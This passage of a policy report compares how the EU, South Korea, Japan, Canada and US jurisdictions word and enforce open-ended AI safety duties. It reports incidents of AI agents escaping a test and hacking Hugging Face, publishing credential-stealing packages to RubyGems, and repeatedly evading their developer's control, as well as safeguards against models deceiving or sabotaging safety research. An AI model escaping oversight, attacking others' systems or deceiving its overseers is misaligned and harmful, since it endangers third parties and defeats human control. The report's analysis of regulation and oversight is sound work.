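EU lawmakers leave gaps like this one on purpose. Since 1985, according to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, the EU has used an approach in which laws state only "essential requirements" and technical standards supply the details. For Article 9, the process has five steps:

1. The Commission sends a standardisation request to CEN and CENELEC, two private organizations whose members are national standards bodies. The current request for the AI Act is M/613.
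2. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, writes a draft. The one for Article 9 has the number prEN 18228.
3. The national standards bodies collect comments on the draft and vote on it, in a stage known as the public enquiry.
4. The Commission checks the result against the law and, if satisfied, publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*.
5. Under Article 40, authorities must then presume that a system built to the standard meets the requirements it covers.

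The European Commission monitors the drafting of the standards but does not write them, according to its *General FAQ*. Companies don't have to follow a harmonised standard, but those that don't must show in some other way that their remaining risk is acceptable. Most will probably follow the standard, because they are then presumed to comply with the law.

The AI standard may still leave open the hardest question, which is how large a gap is acceptable. ISO 14971, the main international standard on risk management for medical devices, requires manufacturers to set their own criteria for acceptable risk and apply them. If the AI standard does the same, the company with the hiring program will choose the gap it considers acceptable, write down its reasons and presume itself compliant. It will also check its own work, because biometric systems, such as face recognition, are the only uses listed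 in the annex that may need an outside assessor.

### Who sits on the committee

National standards bodies send experts to JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members in January 2025 and found that 55 percent came from companies or consultancies. A large company can pay an engineer to attend meetings for years, which few charities can afford.

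The figure overstates industry's control in one respect, because the national bodies cast the formal votes. Engineers who build AI systems also know a good deal about how those systems fail. Even so, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) warn in *Regulating AI Agents* that industry's role in setting standards and the discretion the act gives providers could together weaken the limits on AI agents, which carry out long tasks with little supervision.

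The public has had little chance to object. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports that only one of the main drafts, on quality management, had been through its public enquiry by early 2026. The risk management draft was still confidential, so very few people could read the text that might define "acceptable" as the law uses it. US rulemaking on the same question would normally be public.

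### Late standards, later duties

In its first request, in 2023, the Commission asked for the standards by the end of April 2025. They are now at least a year and a half late. Nannini and colleagues report a new target of the last quarter of 2026. They also report that, as an emergency measure, CEN and CENELEC will publish six of the most delayed drafts after a positive enquiry vote, without the usual further vote.

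The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, before companies had a standard to follow. In July 2026 the EU postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. In the preamble, the EU attributed the delay to late standards and guidance, and to national governments that were slow to set up their authorities.

| Duty | Original start | Start after the Omnibus |
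|---|---|---|
| Duties on general-purpose models | August 2, 2025 | Unchanged |
| High-risk systems for listed uses, such as hiring | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk systems in regulated products, such as medical devices | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
| Ban on AI systems that make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |

The Commission had proposed a more flexible delay. According to CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI*, the duties for listed uses would have started six months after the Commission confirmed that standards or other guidance were available, and those for products after twelve months. The dates now in the law were the latest possible start dates under that proposal. Under the final text, the duties start on those dates whether or not the standards are ready. If the committee never delivers the standards, Article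 41 lets the Commission write "common specifications" itself, subject to several conditions.

The delay will have effects long after 2027 because the act generally does not apply to high-risk systems already on the market when the duties start, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that starts selling its hiring program in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting Article 9. Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change.

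The Omnibus also weakened an open duty that had applied since February 2025, which required companies to ensure, as far as they could, that their staff knew enough about AI. Companies now have to "support the development" of that knowledge, but the law explicitly does not require them to guarantee any particular level. The preamble cites the burden on smaller companies.

The new ban combines exact and open wording in one provision, much as the Take It Down Act does in the United States. The preamble specifies which parts of the body count as intimate and excludes cartoons. Providers may not sell a system made to produce such images. They also may not sell a general image generator that foreseeably and repeatedly produces them, unless it has "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. The preamble lists examples of safeguards, such as filters and training a model to refuse, but providers must still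 work out how many are enough.

### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The EU added its rules on general-purpose models late in the negotiations, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The strictest rules apply to models with "systemic risk". The act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training used more than 10^25 operations, although the provider can argue that its model is an exception. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the models against cyberattacks and report serious incidents.

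No harmonised standard exists for these duties, so a code of practice published in July 2025 serves in its place for now. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, and about a thousand companies, researchers and other groups took part. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

The code is much more detailed than the act. It specifies, for example, that a developer must make its first report within two days if its model seriously disrupts critical infrastructure and within five days after a serious cybersecurity breach. But each developer sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and explains them to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. California gives developers similar freedom but has weaker powers to question how they use it. The AI Office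 can run its own evaluation of a model, require the developer to reduce a risk, or have the model withdrawn from the market.

The code also has less legal force than a harmonised standard. It gives no presumption of compliance, and the Omnibus removed the Commission's power to make a code generally valid across the EU. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, point out that the most detailed rules they found for AI models therefore bind only the companies that signed them. The code defines near misses, but a developer reports one to the AI Office only if it decides that the near miss seriously undermines the case for the model's safety.

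### What the AI Office has learned so far

The AI Office gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and had held it for only four months by early December. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories follow the code. Two incidents from 2026 give an early indication of how the open wording works in practice.

In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a cybersecurity test and broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported this to the EU's AI Office. According to the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, it is unclear whether the EU AI Act required the report. The act defines a serious incident as one that leads to death or serious injury, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental rights law, or serious harm to property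 or the environment. Only harm to property plausibly fits, and "property" here seems to mean physical objects. The European Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they don't bind companies or courts.

In the second incident, in May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' passwords and other credentials. OpenAI did not report it to the AI Office. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that uncertainty about the duty to report may be part of the reason.

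The Hugging Face case also raises the question of which models the reporting duty covers. The act applies to models on the EU market, but the model behind most of the attack was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. A second model involved in the attack went on public sale during the incident, which gave the AI Office a better claim to a report. An incident involving only internal models might go unreported.

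The Omnibus also put the AI Office in charge of many AI systems that companies build on their own general-purpose models. Its officials can enter a company's offices, copy records and question staff. To force a company to cooperate, the AI Office can charge it up to 5 percent of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. For a company with a turnover of €3.65 billion a year, that is up to €500,000 a day.

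A company under investigation can offer commitments, and the AI Office can make them legally binding and close the case. The European Union requires the office to publish these decisions. Over time, the decisions could define "acceptable" through specific measures that other companies can look up, but the company under investigation would often write the first draft of each measure.

### The EU's money is in other laws

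The AI Act offers companies help such as supervised testing schemes, with priority for smaller firms, but it contains no grant program. The EU funds AI through other instruments. The 2021 regulation that set up the Digital Europe Programme assigned AI €2,061,956,000 of the programme's €7,588,000,000 budget for 2021 to 2027. Lawmakers later changed how the budget was divided to make room for computer chips.

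The Digital Europe Programme and the AI Act could hardly have been parts of one bargain. Negotiators agreed on the programme in December 2020, four months before the Commission proposed the Act, so no member of the Parliament could have accepted vague safety duties in exchange for a precise AI budget in the same law. Even without such a trade, the EU set an AI budget to the nearest thousand euros and created a duty to make risk "acceptable".

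The Omnibus added a sentence to the AI Act requiring that the AI Office receive "adequate resources" to enforce the act, "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure". "Adequate" is one of the vaguest words in safety law, but EU lawmakers could use it for a public office's funding because the EU's annual budget sets the figure later.

### South Korea leaves the threshold to a decree

South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on January 22, 2026, combines support for industry with safety duties in one statute. This makes it a better comparison with the Great American AI Act draft than anything in the EU. The support provisions cover training data, data centers, industrial clusters, skilled workers, and help for small companies and start-ups. They mostly allow or instruct the government to provide support without stating how much it will spend. The sums are in the national budget, where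 the government proposed 10.1 trillion won (roughly $7 billion) for AI in 2026.

The safety provisions leave many of their details to a presidential decree, a set of binding rules that the executive issues under a statute. The act lists areas such as health care, hiring and lending in which AI can count as "high-impact", and lets the decree add more. It also requires developers of very large models to identify and reduce risks, but the decree decides which models are large enough. Schwab and colleagues explain that a model must meet three conditions at once:

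- its developer used at least 10^26 operations to train it
- it is among the most advanced of its time
- its potential effects are severe enough

A model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose a systemic risk in the EU but falls outside the Korean category. The Korean act also leaves part of its scope to the decree, which defines the systems that are exempt because they serve only national defense or security.

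The highest fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, which would be a small sum for a large developer. A company can be fined for failing to tell users that they are dealing with certain kinds of AI, failing to appoint a local representative when the law requires one, or disobeying an order from the ministry in charge. It can be fined for poor risk management only if the ministry has ordered it to correct the problem and it has refused. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it fines anyone.

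Schwab and colleagues found that neither the act nor the decree created a channel for reporting serious incidents. The closest equivalent was in voluntary guidelines, in which the financial regulator asks banks and other financial companies to report AI incidents that could spread through the financial system. The guidelines set no deadline, although the government was consulting on a further notice for developers of the largest models.

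### Japan does without penalties

Japan's parliament passed its AI promotion law in May 2025. The law set up a strategy office under the prime minister, told the government to write a national plan for AI, and asked companies to cooperate with the government's measures. The government may investigate cases in which AI has harmed people's rights and give the companies involved guidance or advice, but it cannot fine them under this law.

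Japan's government left penalties out of its AI law for two main reasons. Officials thought that existing laws, such as those on privacy, copyright and crime, already covered many of the harms. They also worried that Japan was behind other rich countries in developing and using AI, and that new penalties would discourage companies further. A law without penalties also needs less exact wording, because companies can't be fined under it for misreading it.

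Companies can face pressure to follow the government's guidance even without fines. One expert on Japan told Schwab and colleagues that companies take a ministry's guidance to mean "obey". This is one person's account, and a foreign developer with little business in Japan may feel less pressure than a local company that deals with the ministry every month.

The Japanese government is much more specific when it buys AI than when it regulates it. Under its 2026 procurement guideline, officials complete check sheets before they adopt a generative AI system. Suppliers have to show that the system meets the requirements, and officials check it again after a major model update. A purchasing official has to accept or reject a particular product at a particular price, so a general request for cooperation would be of little use.

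Japan's spending plans are also easier to quantify than its safety policy. In November 2024 the government promised more than 10 trillion yen, about $65 billion, in public support for AI and computer chips by fiscal year 2030. As in the EU, this promise was separate from the AI law.

### Canada's undefined "high-impact system"

Canada's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022 as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act's main duties would have applied to "high-impact systems", and the cabinet would have set the criteria for these in regulations after the bill passed. The people responsible for such a system would have had to assess and reduce the risks of harm and biased output, also in line with regulations.

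Recent US bills usually define exactly whom they cover but leave open how much care is enough. The Canadian bill left both questions open, but it set the maximum fine for breaking these duties at the greater of C$10 million or 3 percent of global revenue.

The government expected to need at least two years to write the regulations. Critics objected that it was asking Parliament to approve an empty framework. In late 2023 the minister responsible, François-Philippe Champagne, proposed adding seven classes of high-impact system to the bill, including systems used in hiring, health care, courts and policing. The bill was still in committee when the prime minister suspended Parliament in January 2025, and it lapsed.

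Meanwhile the government had put figures on its support for AI. The federal budget of April 2024 promised C$2.4 billion, including:

- C$2 billion over five years for computing power
- C$200 million for AI start-ups and the adoption of AI
- C$50 million for an AI safety institute
- C$5.1 million for the commissioner who would have enforced the new act

The C$2 billion for computing was almost 400 times the commissioner's budget. In December 2024 the government divided the computing money into up to C$1 billion for public supercomputers, up to C$700 million for private and academic data centers, and up to C$300 million to help companies pay for computing.

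Canada has since kept the testing and dropped the general duties. In its 2026 national strategy, the government promises to expand the renamed safety institute but gives it no power over developers. An expert told Schwab and colleagues not to expect a general AI law, because the government's priority is to help Canadian companies sell AI.

### How typical these laws are

The four approaches differ in which parts of a duty they leave open:

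| Law | Whom does it cover? | What conduct is enough? | Who supplies the details? | Highest fine for breaking the main duties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of systems for listed uses and products | Remaining risk is "acceptable" | Standards committee, companies and authorities | €15 million or 3 percent of turnover |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Partly set by decree | Identify and reduce risks | The president's decree and the ministry | 30 million won |
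| Japan's AI promotion law | Companies that develop or use AI | Cooperate with the government | Ministries, through guidance | None |
| Canada's lapsed bill | Left to regulations | Measures in line with regulations | The cabinet and the minister | C$10 million or 3 percent of revenue |

Schwab and colleagues looked for similar patterns in 20 jurisdictions that have no frontier developer of their own, counting the EU as one. They read 101 laws, guidelines, strategies and bills that dealt with general-purpose AI up to July 30, 2026, and recorded 382 provisions on risk assessment, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 85 of these, or 22 percent, were in binding law. The EU had 26 of the binding provisions and Brazil had 18, while ten jurisdictions, including Japan, had none.

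The open conduct standard is clearest in provisions on testing. The researchers found 136 provisions on evaluating or verifying AI. Most did not specify what result would count as a pass. Ninety of them allowed or required self-assessment. Six were in binding law, and only two of those, one in the EU and one in South Korea, imposed a duty on the company that built the model.

Binding instruments were also less likely to define general-purpose AI or something similar. Only five of the 20 did, compared with nearly half of the guidelines and other non-binding texts. A ministry can define a term in a guideline without excluding anyone from a duty or exposing anyone to a fine, but companies would have a reason to fight over the same definition in a statute.

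The strictest combinations of duties outside the EU were in bills from Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, none of which had passed. Strict duties may make a bill harder to pass, or sponsors may be more willing to include them when they don't expect the bill to pass. Four bills are too few to tell whether either explanation is right. In Chile, two experts expected the bill to go no further, and one recalled that companies, academics and civil society groups had all opposed it at public hearings.

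The researchers chose the jurisdictions deliberately and built their categories partly from EU law, so the study's percentages may not hold elsewhere and may make the EU look better than it should. They also left out subsidies, so the study can show that open or non-binding safety duties are common, but not that the same governments are more precise about money.

### Which American explanations survive

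The explanation from budget procedure still applies, but in a more general form than the one that fits Congress. How exact the wording is seems to depend more on the type of document than on the subject. Canada, the EU and South Korea all put their figures in budgets or spending programs, where officials need them. When money appears in a regulatory law, the wording can be as vague as that of a safety duty, as it is in the Korean support provisions and the AI Office's "adequate resources".

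The Senate's Byrd rule explains only the American case, since the EU and South Korea have no such rule and still passed laws that leave the details of safety duties open.

Credit claiming is a weaker explanation in Canada and Japan, where legislators usually vote with their party and voters have less reason to credit one member with a national computing program. The cabinet can still claim credit for the whole sum. That would explain why governments announce round totals such as 10 trillion yen, but it doesn't explain why they leave safety duties open.

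Blame avoidance explains Canada especially poorly. A cabinet that leaves the definition of "high-impact" to its own regulations has no separate agency to blame, and unless it loses an election first, it will have to write the definition and answer for it. The cabinet could still postpone an argument with industry until after the vote. But the earlier delegation model offers a simpler explanation, because a cabinet that delegates to itself faces almost no bias and gives up very little control.

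Uncertainty is the strongest explanation for the vague wording, though it doesn't account for every undefined term. It fits Article 9, which covers everything from hiring software to medical devices and could not sensibly set one number for acceptable risk. It fits the Canadian bill less well. Champagne produced his seven classes within a year and a half of introducing the bill, and they required no scientific discovery, so the government could probably have included a similar list from the start.

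The need for agreement also helps explain vague wording in the EU, but its influence there predates negotiations over AI. Before 1985, European governments tried to write technical details into product laws, which required unanimous agreement and could take years to pass. Leaving the details to standards bodies made agreement easier, and the AI Act inherited that method. The act's open wording is therefore weak evidence that its negotiators gave up safety to win votes.

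South Korea fits the American findings less well. In Epstein and O'Halloran's data, Congress gave the executive less discretion when the other party held the presidency. The Korean parliament passed the AI Basic Act on December 26, 2024, when the opposition held a majority and had impeached the president twelve days earlier, yet the act left major details to a presidential decree. Korean laws routinely do this, so habit alone may explain it. But neither party knew who would be president when the decree was written, and each could hope it would be its own candidate.

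## Whether open-ended AI duties are enforced in the United States

No U.S. state has announced a fine under a law written specifically for frontier AI models. But in 2026, state attorneys general and the Federal Trade Commission pursued the largest developers under older and even less specific consumer protection laws. So vague wording alone can't explain why some duties go unenforced.

### What enforcement requires

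Suppose a law requires "reasonable care", and a developer skips a test of whether its model helps people make viruses. Before the developer pays for this, the state needs:

- a settled meaning, so that a regulation, a court ruling or common practice establishes that reasonable care includes the virus test
- an enforcer with authority, such as an attorney general who may sue over this particular duty
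- information about the breach, from a report, an audit, an employee or a subpoena
- staff and money, because someone has to read the evidence and argue the case against the company's lawyers
- a penalty worth imposing, which means a fine or court order that costs the developer more than the test would have

An agency with investigators and subpoena power can make up for some gaps in a law. It can find breaches that nobody reported, and it can settle the meaning of a word by winning cases. Clear wording does much less to make up for a lack of investigators.

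### New York City's hiring-algorithm law

New York City has enforced Local Law 144 since July 2023. It covers automated employment decision tools, such as a program that scores job applications. An employer may use one only if an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants.

The audit's main result is an impact ratio, which *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) defines as one group's selection rate divided by that of the most favored group. If a tool advances 40 percent of men and 30 percent of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that publishes a ratio of 0.5 has complied, though applicants might still sue under discrimination law.

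The duty to publish is easy to check from outside. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues sent 155 student investigators to look for the documents on behalf of job seekers. Of 391 employers, 18 (less than 5 percent) had posted an audit and 13 had posted the notice to applicants. The 373 employers without a posted audit did not necessarily break the law, because some may not have used such a tool and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs.

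The city's rules give employers a lot of room in making that decision. They cover a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a human judgment. A company whose recruiters consider a score alongside an interview can conclude that the score doesn't get the most weight and publish nothing. Outsiders have no way to check that conclusion. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* calls the employers' discretion "unfettered".

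This discretion may also skew which audits employers publish. Wright and colleagues found that nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, the level below which American regulators traditionally suspect discrimination. Most hiring tools may be fair by this measure, but an employer with a bad result also has a reason to conclude that the law doesn't apply to it.

The duty to publish an audit is clearer than what the audit must contain. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules leave many details to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

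In December 2025, New York State Comptroller Thomas DiNapoli published an audit of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law. The audit called enforcement "ineffective" and criticized the handling of complaints and the accuracy of compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The Comptroller's newsletter, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), said the city's consumer agency had trouble spotting breaches when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted audits. Applicants who don't know that a program rejected them have no reason to complain about it, so an agency that waits for complaints will rarely receive any in these cases.

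New York City's enforcement agency and New York State auditors both reviewed the same 32 companies for compliance with Local Law 144. The city agency found one potential breach, while the auditors found 17, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). Both applied the same law, so its wording can't account for most of the difference. Better checking by the auditors probably does, although they may also have read the rules more strictly.

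The penalties look small. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026) gives $500 for a first violation, with higher amounts for later ones. The maximum for later violations is $1,500, however, and each day of use counts separately. An employer that used an unaudited tool every day for a year could owe

$500 + (364 × $1,500) = $546,500.

That is enough to make most employers buy an audit if they expect the city to find them. The consumer agency has since agreed to most of the Comptroller's recommendations, as Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

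### Colorado's duty of reasonable care never took effect

Colorado's 2024 AI Act came closest to the open duty this report has been describing. It required companies that developed or used high-risk AI systems to take "reasonable care" to protect people from algorithmic discrimination in decisions such as hiring, lending and housing. The act gave some help with the meaning. A company that carried out certain steps, such as regular impact assessments, would enjoy a presumption that it had taken reasonable care. The state's attorney general would have enforced the duty, but the start date kept moving:

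| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2024 | Governor Jared Polis signs the act, which is to start on February 1, 2026 |
| August 2025 | The legislature postpones the start to June 30, 2026 |
| April 2026 | The AI developer xAI sues, and a federal court blocks enforcement on April 27 |
| May 14, 2026 | Polis signs a replacement, SB 26-189 |
| October 26, 2026 | The attorney general holds a hearing on draft rules |
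| January 1, 2027 | The replacement is due to take effect |

Colorado's 2024 duty of reasonable care never took effect, so no company could break it. Opposition in the legislature and a lawsuit stopped the act before any judge had to decide what reasonable care required. Colorado's experience is therefore weak evidence that courts can't apply such wording, but it does show that an open-ended duty can attract enough resistance to be replaced before it takes effect. CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law* reports that lawmakers had been working on revisions ever since the governor signed the original act.

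Colorado's 2024 act required companies to prevent discrimination, while its replacement mainly requires notices, according to *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026). When an automated tool contributes to a decision against someone, such as refusing a loan, the company has 30 days to describe the decision and the tool's role in plain language. It must also explain how to ask for a human review.

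Colorado's law still contains some open-ended terms. It applies when a tool "materially influences" a decision, and the attorney general's draft rules offered a lower and a higher threshold for that phrase, according to a Chinese-language news report, 葉's *科羅拉多州新AI監管法徵意見 聚焦自動化決策技術責任* (2026). Suppose a landlord's program ranks 50 applicants and a manager reads all 50 files. The ranking would probably count as material influence under the lower threshold, but under the higher one the landlord could argue that the manager decided independently. Employers in New York have made much the same argument.

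Only the attorney general can enforce the replacement. Until 2030, companies normally get 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty, unless the violation was knowing or repeated. The attorney general's office said it would concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, that this statement doesn't bind the office later and gives no examples of an egregious violation. The Chamber wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties.

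In early December 2026, Colorado had nothing to enforce, and its replacement law was less than a month from taking effect. *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reports that the suspension that followed xAI's lawsuit over the old act was still in place in October. The new statute, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly), contains an appropriation as well as duties on companies.

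### No known penalty under the state frontier laws

There is no known penalty under any of the three state laws on frontier models. New York's RAISE Act doesn't take effect until January 1, 2027, and no investigation under Illinois's SB 315 has become public. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. Since then, there has been one detailed public allegation of a violation and one major incident that the law didn't cover.

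In February 2026 the Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking its own published framework, which California's SB 53 makes binding. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. OpenAI had released a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, that it rated as a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its framework required special safeguards for such models, to stop them from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project said OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

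OpenAI replied that these safeguards were necessary only for a model that combined high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability. It conceded that its framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the safety report published with the model. It also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes.

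Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the same documents and didn't find them ambiguous. The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

Of the cases here, this one best supports the idea that vagueness prevents enforcement. The evidence was public, the attorney general had authority, and fines could have reached millions of dollars. The main doubt was about what the framework required. A company that writes its own rule can explain afterwards what it meant, and a prosecutor would have to persuade a judge that the company had misread its own document. The prosecutor might succeed, but this would be a poor choice for the first case under a new law.

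*The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents took part in the July escape and 700 in the attack on Hugging Face. California officials concluded that the attack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Exact wording like this tells a company where its duty ends, and here it excluded one of the most alarming AI incidents so far because nobody was hurt. A vaguer phrase, such as "serious loss of control", would have given the state a much better argument.

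SB 53 is also weak on the other conditions. The state depends heavily on insiders for information, but late amendments narrowed the protections for employees who report dangers, according to Winshell's *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (2025). In November 2026, the Carnegie Endowment report by Ziosi and others still listed basic questions as open, including how much detail a framework needs and how officials should sort the incident reports they receive. If the state learned of a dangerous model, it could not use SB 53 to switch it off. Perez found that state AI laws create duties to report, assess and disclose, but give no official the power to halt a running system.

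### California sues under older laws

California acted in another way when its attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack in September and subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of that month (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). A coalition of 15 states had already demanded information from the company (Pennsylvania Attorney General, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). Bonta sued on November 16, less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack.

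The title page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the Unfair Competition Law and the public nuisance law, neither of which mentions AI. It does not cite SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law bans "unfair, unlawful, or fraudulent" business practices, as Lecher (2026) summarizes it in *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*. The public nuisance law lets the state act against conduct that endangers the community.

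Bonta alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it. He also alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards. OpenAI told his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but according to the complaint it refused to give details of all these incidents. In *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, Boone (2026) reports that a company spokesperson said every major AI lab faces the same problem and that OpenAI had engaged constructively with the attorney general. No court has ruled on the allegations.

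The ban on unfair practices is far more open-ended than anything in SB 53, but California's courts have been interpreting it for decades, so both sides can argue from earlier cases. It also covers statements, so if OpenAI promised constant monitoring and didn't provide it, Bonta can prove deception without establishing how much monitoring is enough. The basic penalty is at most $2,500 per violation, compared with SB 53's $1 million, but Bonta is also asking the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up profits.

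Other states have done the same over chatbots. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on ten counts, including negligence and violating the state's ban on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). By November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to children and dangerous advice to adults.

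### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC is the best example of a US agency enforcing open-ended duties. Congress created it in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition", and in 1938 added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices". Congress did not have computers in mind in 1938, but in October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had used its consumer protection powers to subpoena Anthropic and OpenAI. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

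The FTC can enforce open-ended duties partly because it already has its own lawyers and investigators, so it doesn't have to set up an office before opening a case. It can also demand documents and testimony, and ask a federal court to enforce the demand, whereas an AI company can refuse a request from the government's testing center.

Third, the words have acquired a fairly definite meaning. In 1980 the FTC published a test for unfairness, and Congress wrote a version of it into law in 1994. A practice is unfair if it meets all of these conditions:

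- it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it

The last condition resembles the test for acceptable mitigation in the Great American AI Act draft, but judges and officials have already applied the FTC's version to actual injuries in many cases.

Data security cases show how the meaning of "unfair" developed. After hackers broke into the hotel company Wyndham's computers three times, the FTC sued Wyndham for having unfairly weak security. Wyndham argued that the word "unfair" hadn't given it fair notice of what security it needed. A federal appeals court rejected that argument in 2015, partly because the FTC had already published complaints against other companies with similar failings, which a company's lawyers could read to see what to avoid.

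The FTC has applied the same reasoning to AI. In 2023 it accused the pharmacy chain Rite Aid of using facial recognition to identify suspected shoplifters without reasonable safeguards, which led staff to confront innocent customers. Rite Aid settled and agreed not to use the technology for five years, so an open-ended term led to a specific, checkable ban for one company.

Even the FTC can't always enforce open-ended wording. In 2018 another appeals court threw out its order against LabMD, a medical laboratory, because the order told the company to have a "reasonable" security program without saying what that meant. The FTC couldn't expect a judge to punish a breach of an order that vague, even though Congress could write the same standard into a statute. The agency also usually can't seek penalties for a first unfair practice, only for a violation of an existing order.

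The 2026 subpoenas are also only the start of a case. They show that the FTC can investigate under an open standard, but the agency has not found that either company broke the law. Broad discretion makes it hard for outsiders to judge why an agency chose its targets. Given the administration's earlier clashes with Anthropic, some people will suspect the FTC's motives whether or not they have reason to.

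### Duties on the government itself

Vague wording may not be the main obstacle, because federal agencies also appear to fall short on their own AI tasks, which often come with a named official and an exact deadline. For *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance* (2023), Christie Lawrence, Isaac Cui and Daniel Ho looked for public evidence that agencies had carried out 45 requirements from two executive orders and the AI in Government Act of 2020. They found it for fewer than 40 percent. They also checked up to 220 agencies for the lists of AI uses that one of the orders required. Nearly half had not published one, including some that clearly used machine learning.

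Agencies may have done some of this work without publishing it, so the true completion rate could be higher. But the White House budget office clearly missed an important deadline. The 2020 act gave it 270 days, until September 2021, to issue guidance on agencies' use of AI. It issued the final guidance in March 2024, about two and a half years late.

Agencies' compliance improved for a while. In 2024 GAO found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and hiring tasks it examined from President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The White House was following these tasks closely, and they were only a small part of a very long order. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, so the results didn't last even though agencies had completed the tasks promptly.

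Agencies seldom face penalties for missing deadlines, though a court may eventually order them to act. The budget office, for example, isn't fined for being late. Agencies also often supply the only information about their own compliance. A state review in 2026 criticized New York City for relying on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). The city replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools, which could reflect better reporting, more use of AI, or both.

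### Vagueness or missing capacity?

Putting the cases side by side makes it easier to see which conditions mattered:

| Law | What was in place | What was missing | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | A clear duty to publish, an enforcer, daily penalties | Active checks, and an outside test of whom the law covers | The city found 1 potential breach where the state found 17 |
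| Colorado's 2024 act | An enforcer and a presumption to guide companies | A start date that held | Repealed before use |
| SB 53 | An enforcer and fines of up to $1 million | Clear frameworks, and a definition that covered the main incident | No known penalty |
| California's Unfair Competition Law | Case law, subpoenas, experienced lawyers | Full information from OpenAI, according to the state | Lawsuit pending |
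| FTC Act | Case law, investigators, subpoenas | A fine for most first breaches | Investigations under way |
| Federal AI tasks | Named officials and deadlines | Any real penalty for delay | Under 40 percent confirmed in the 2023 study |

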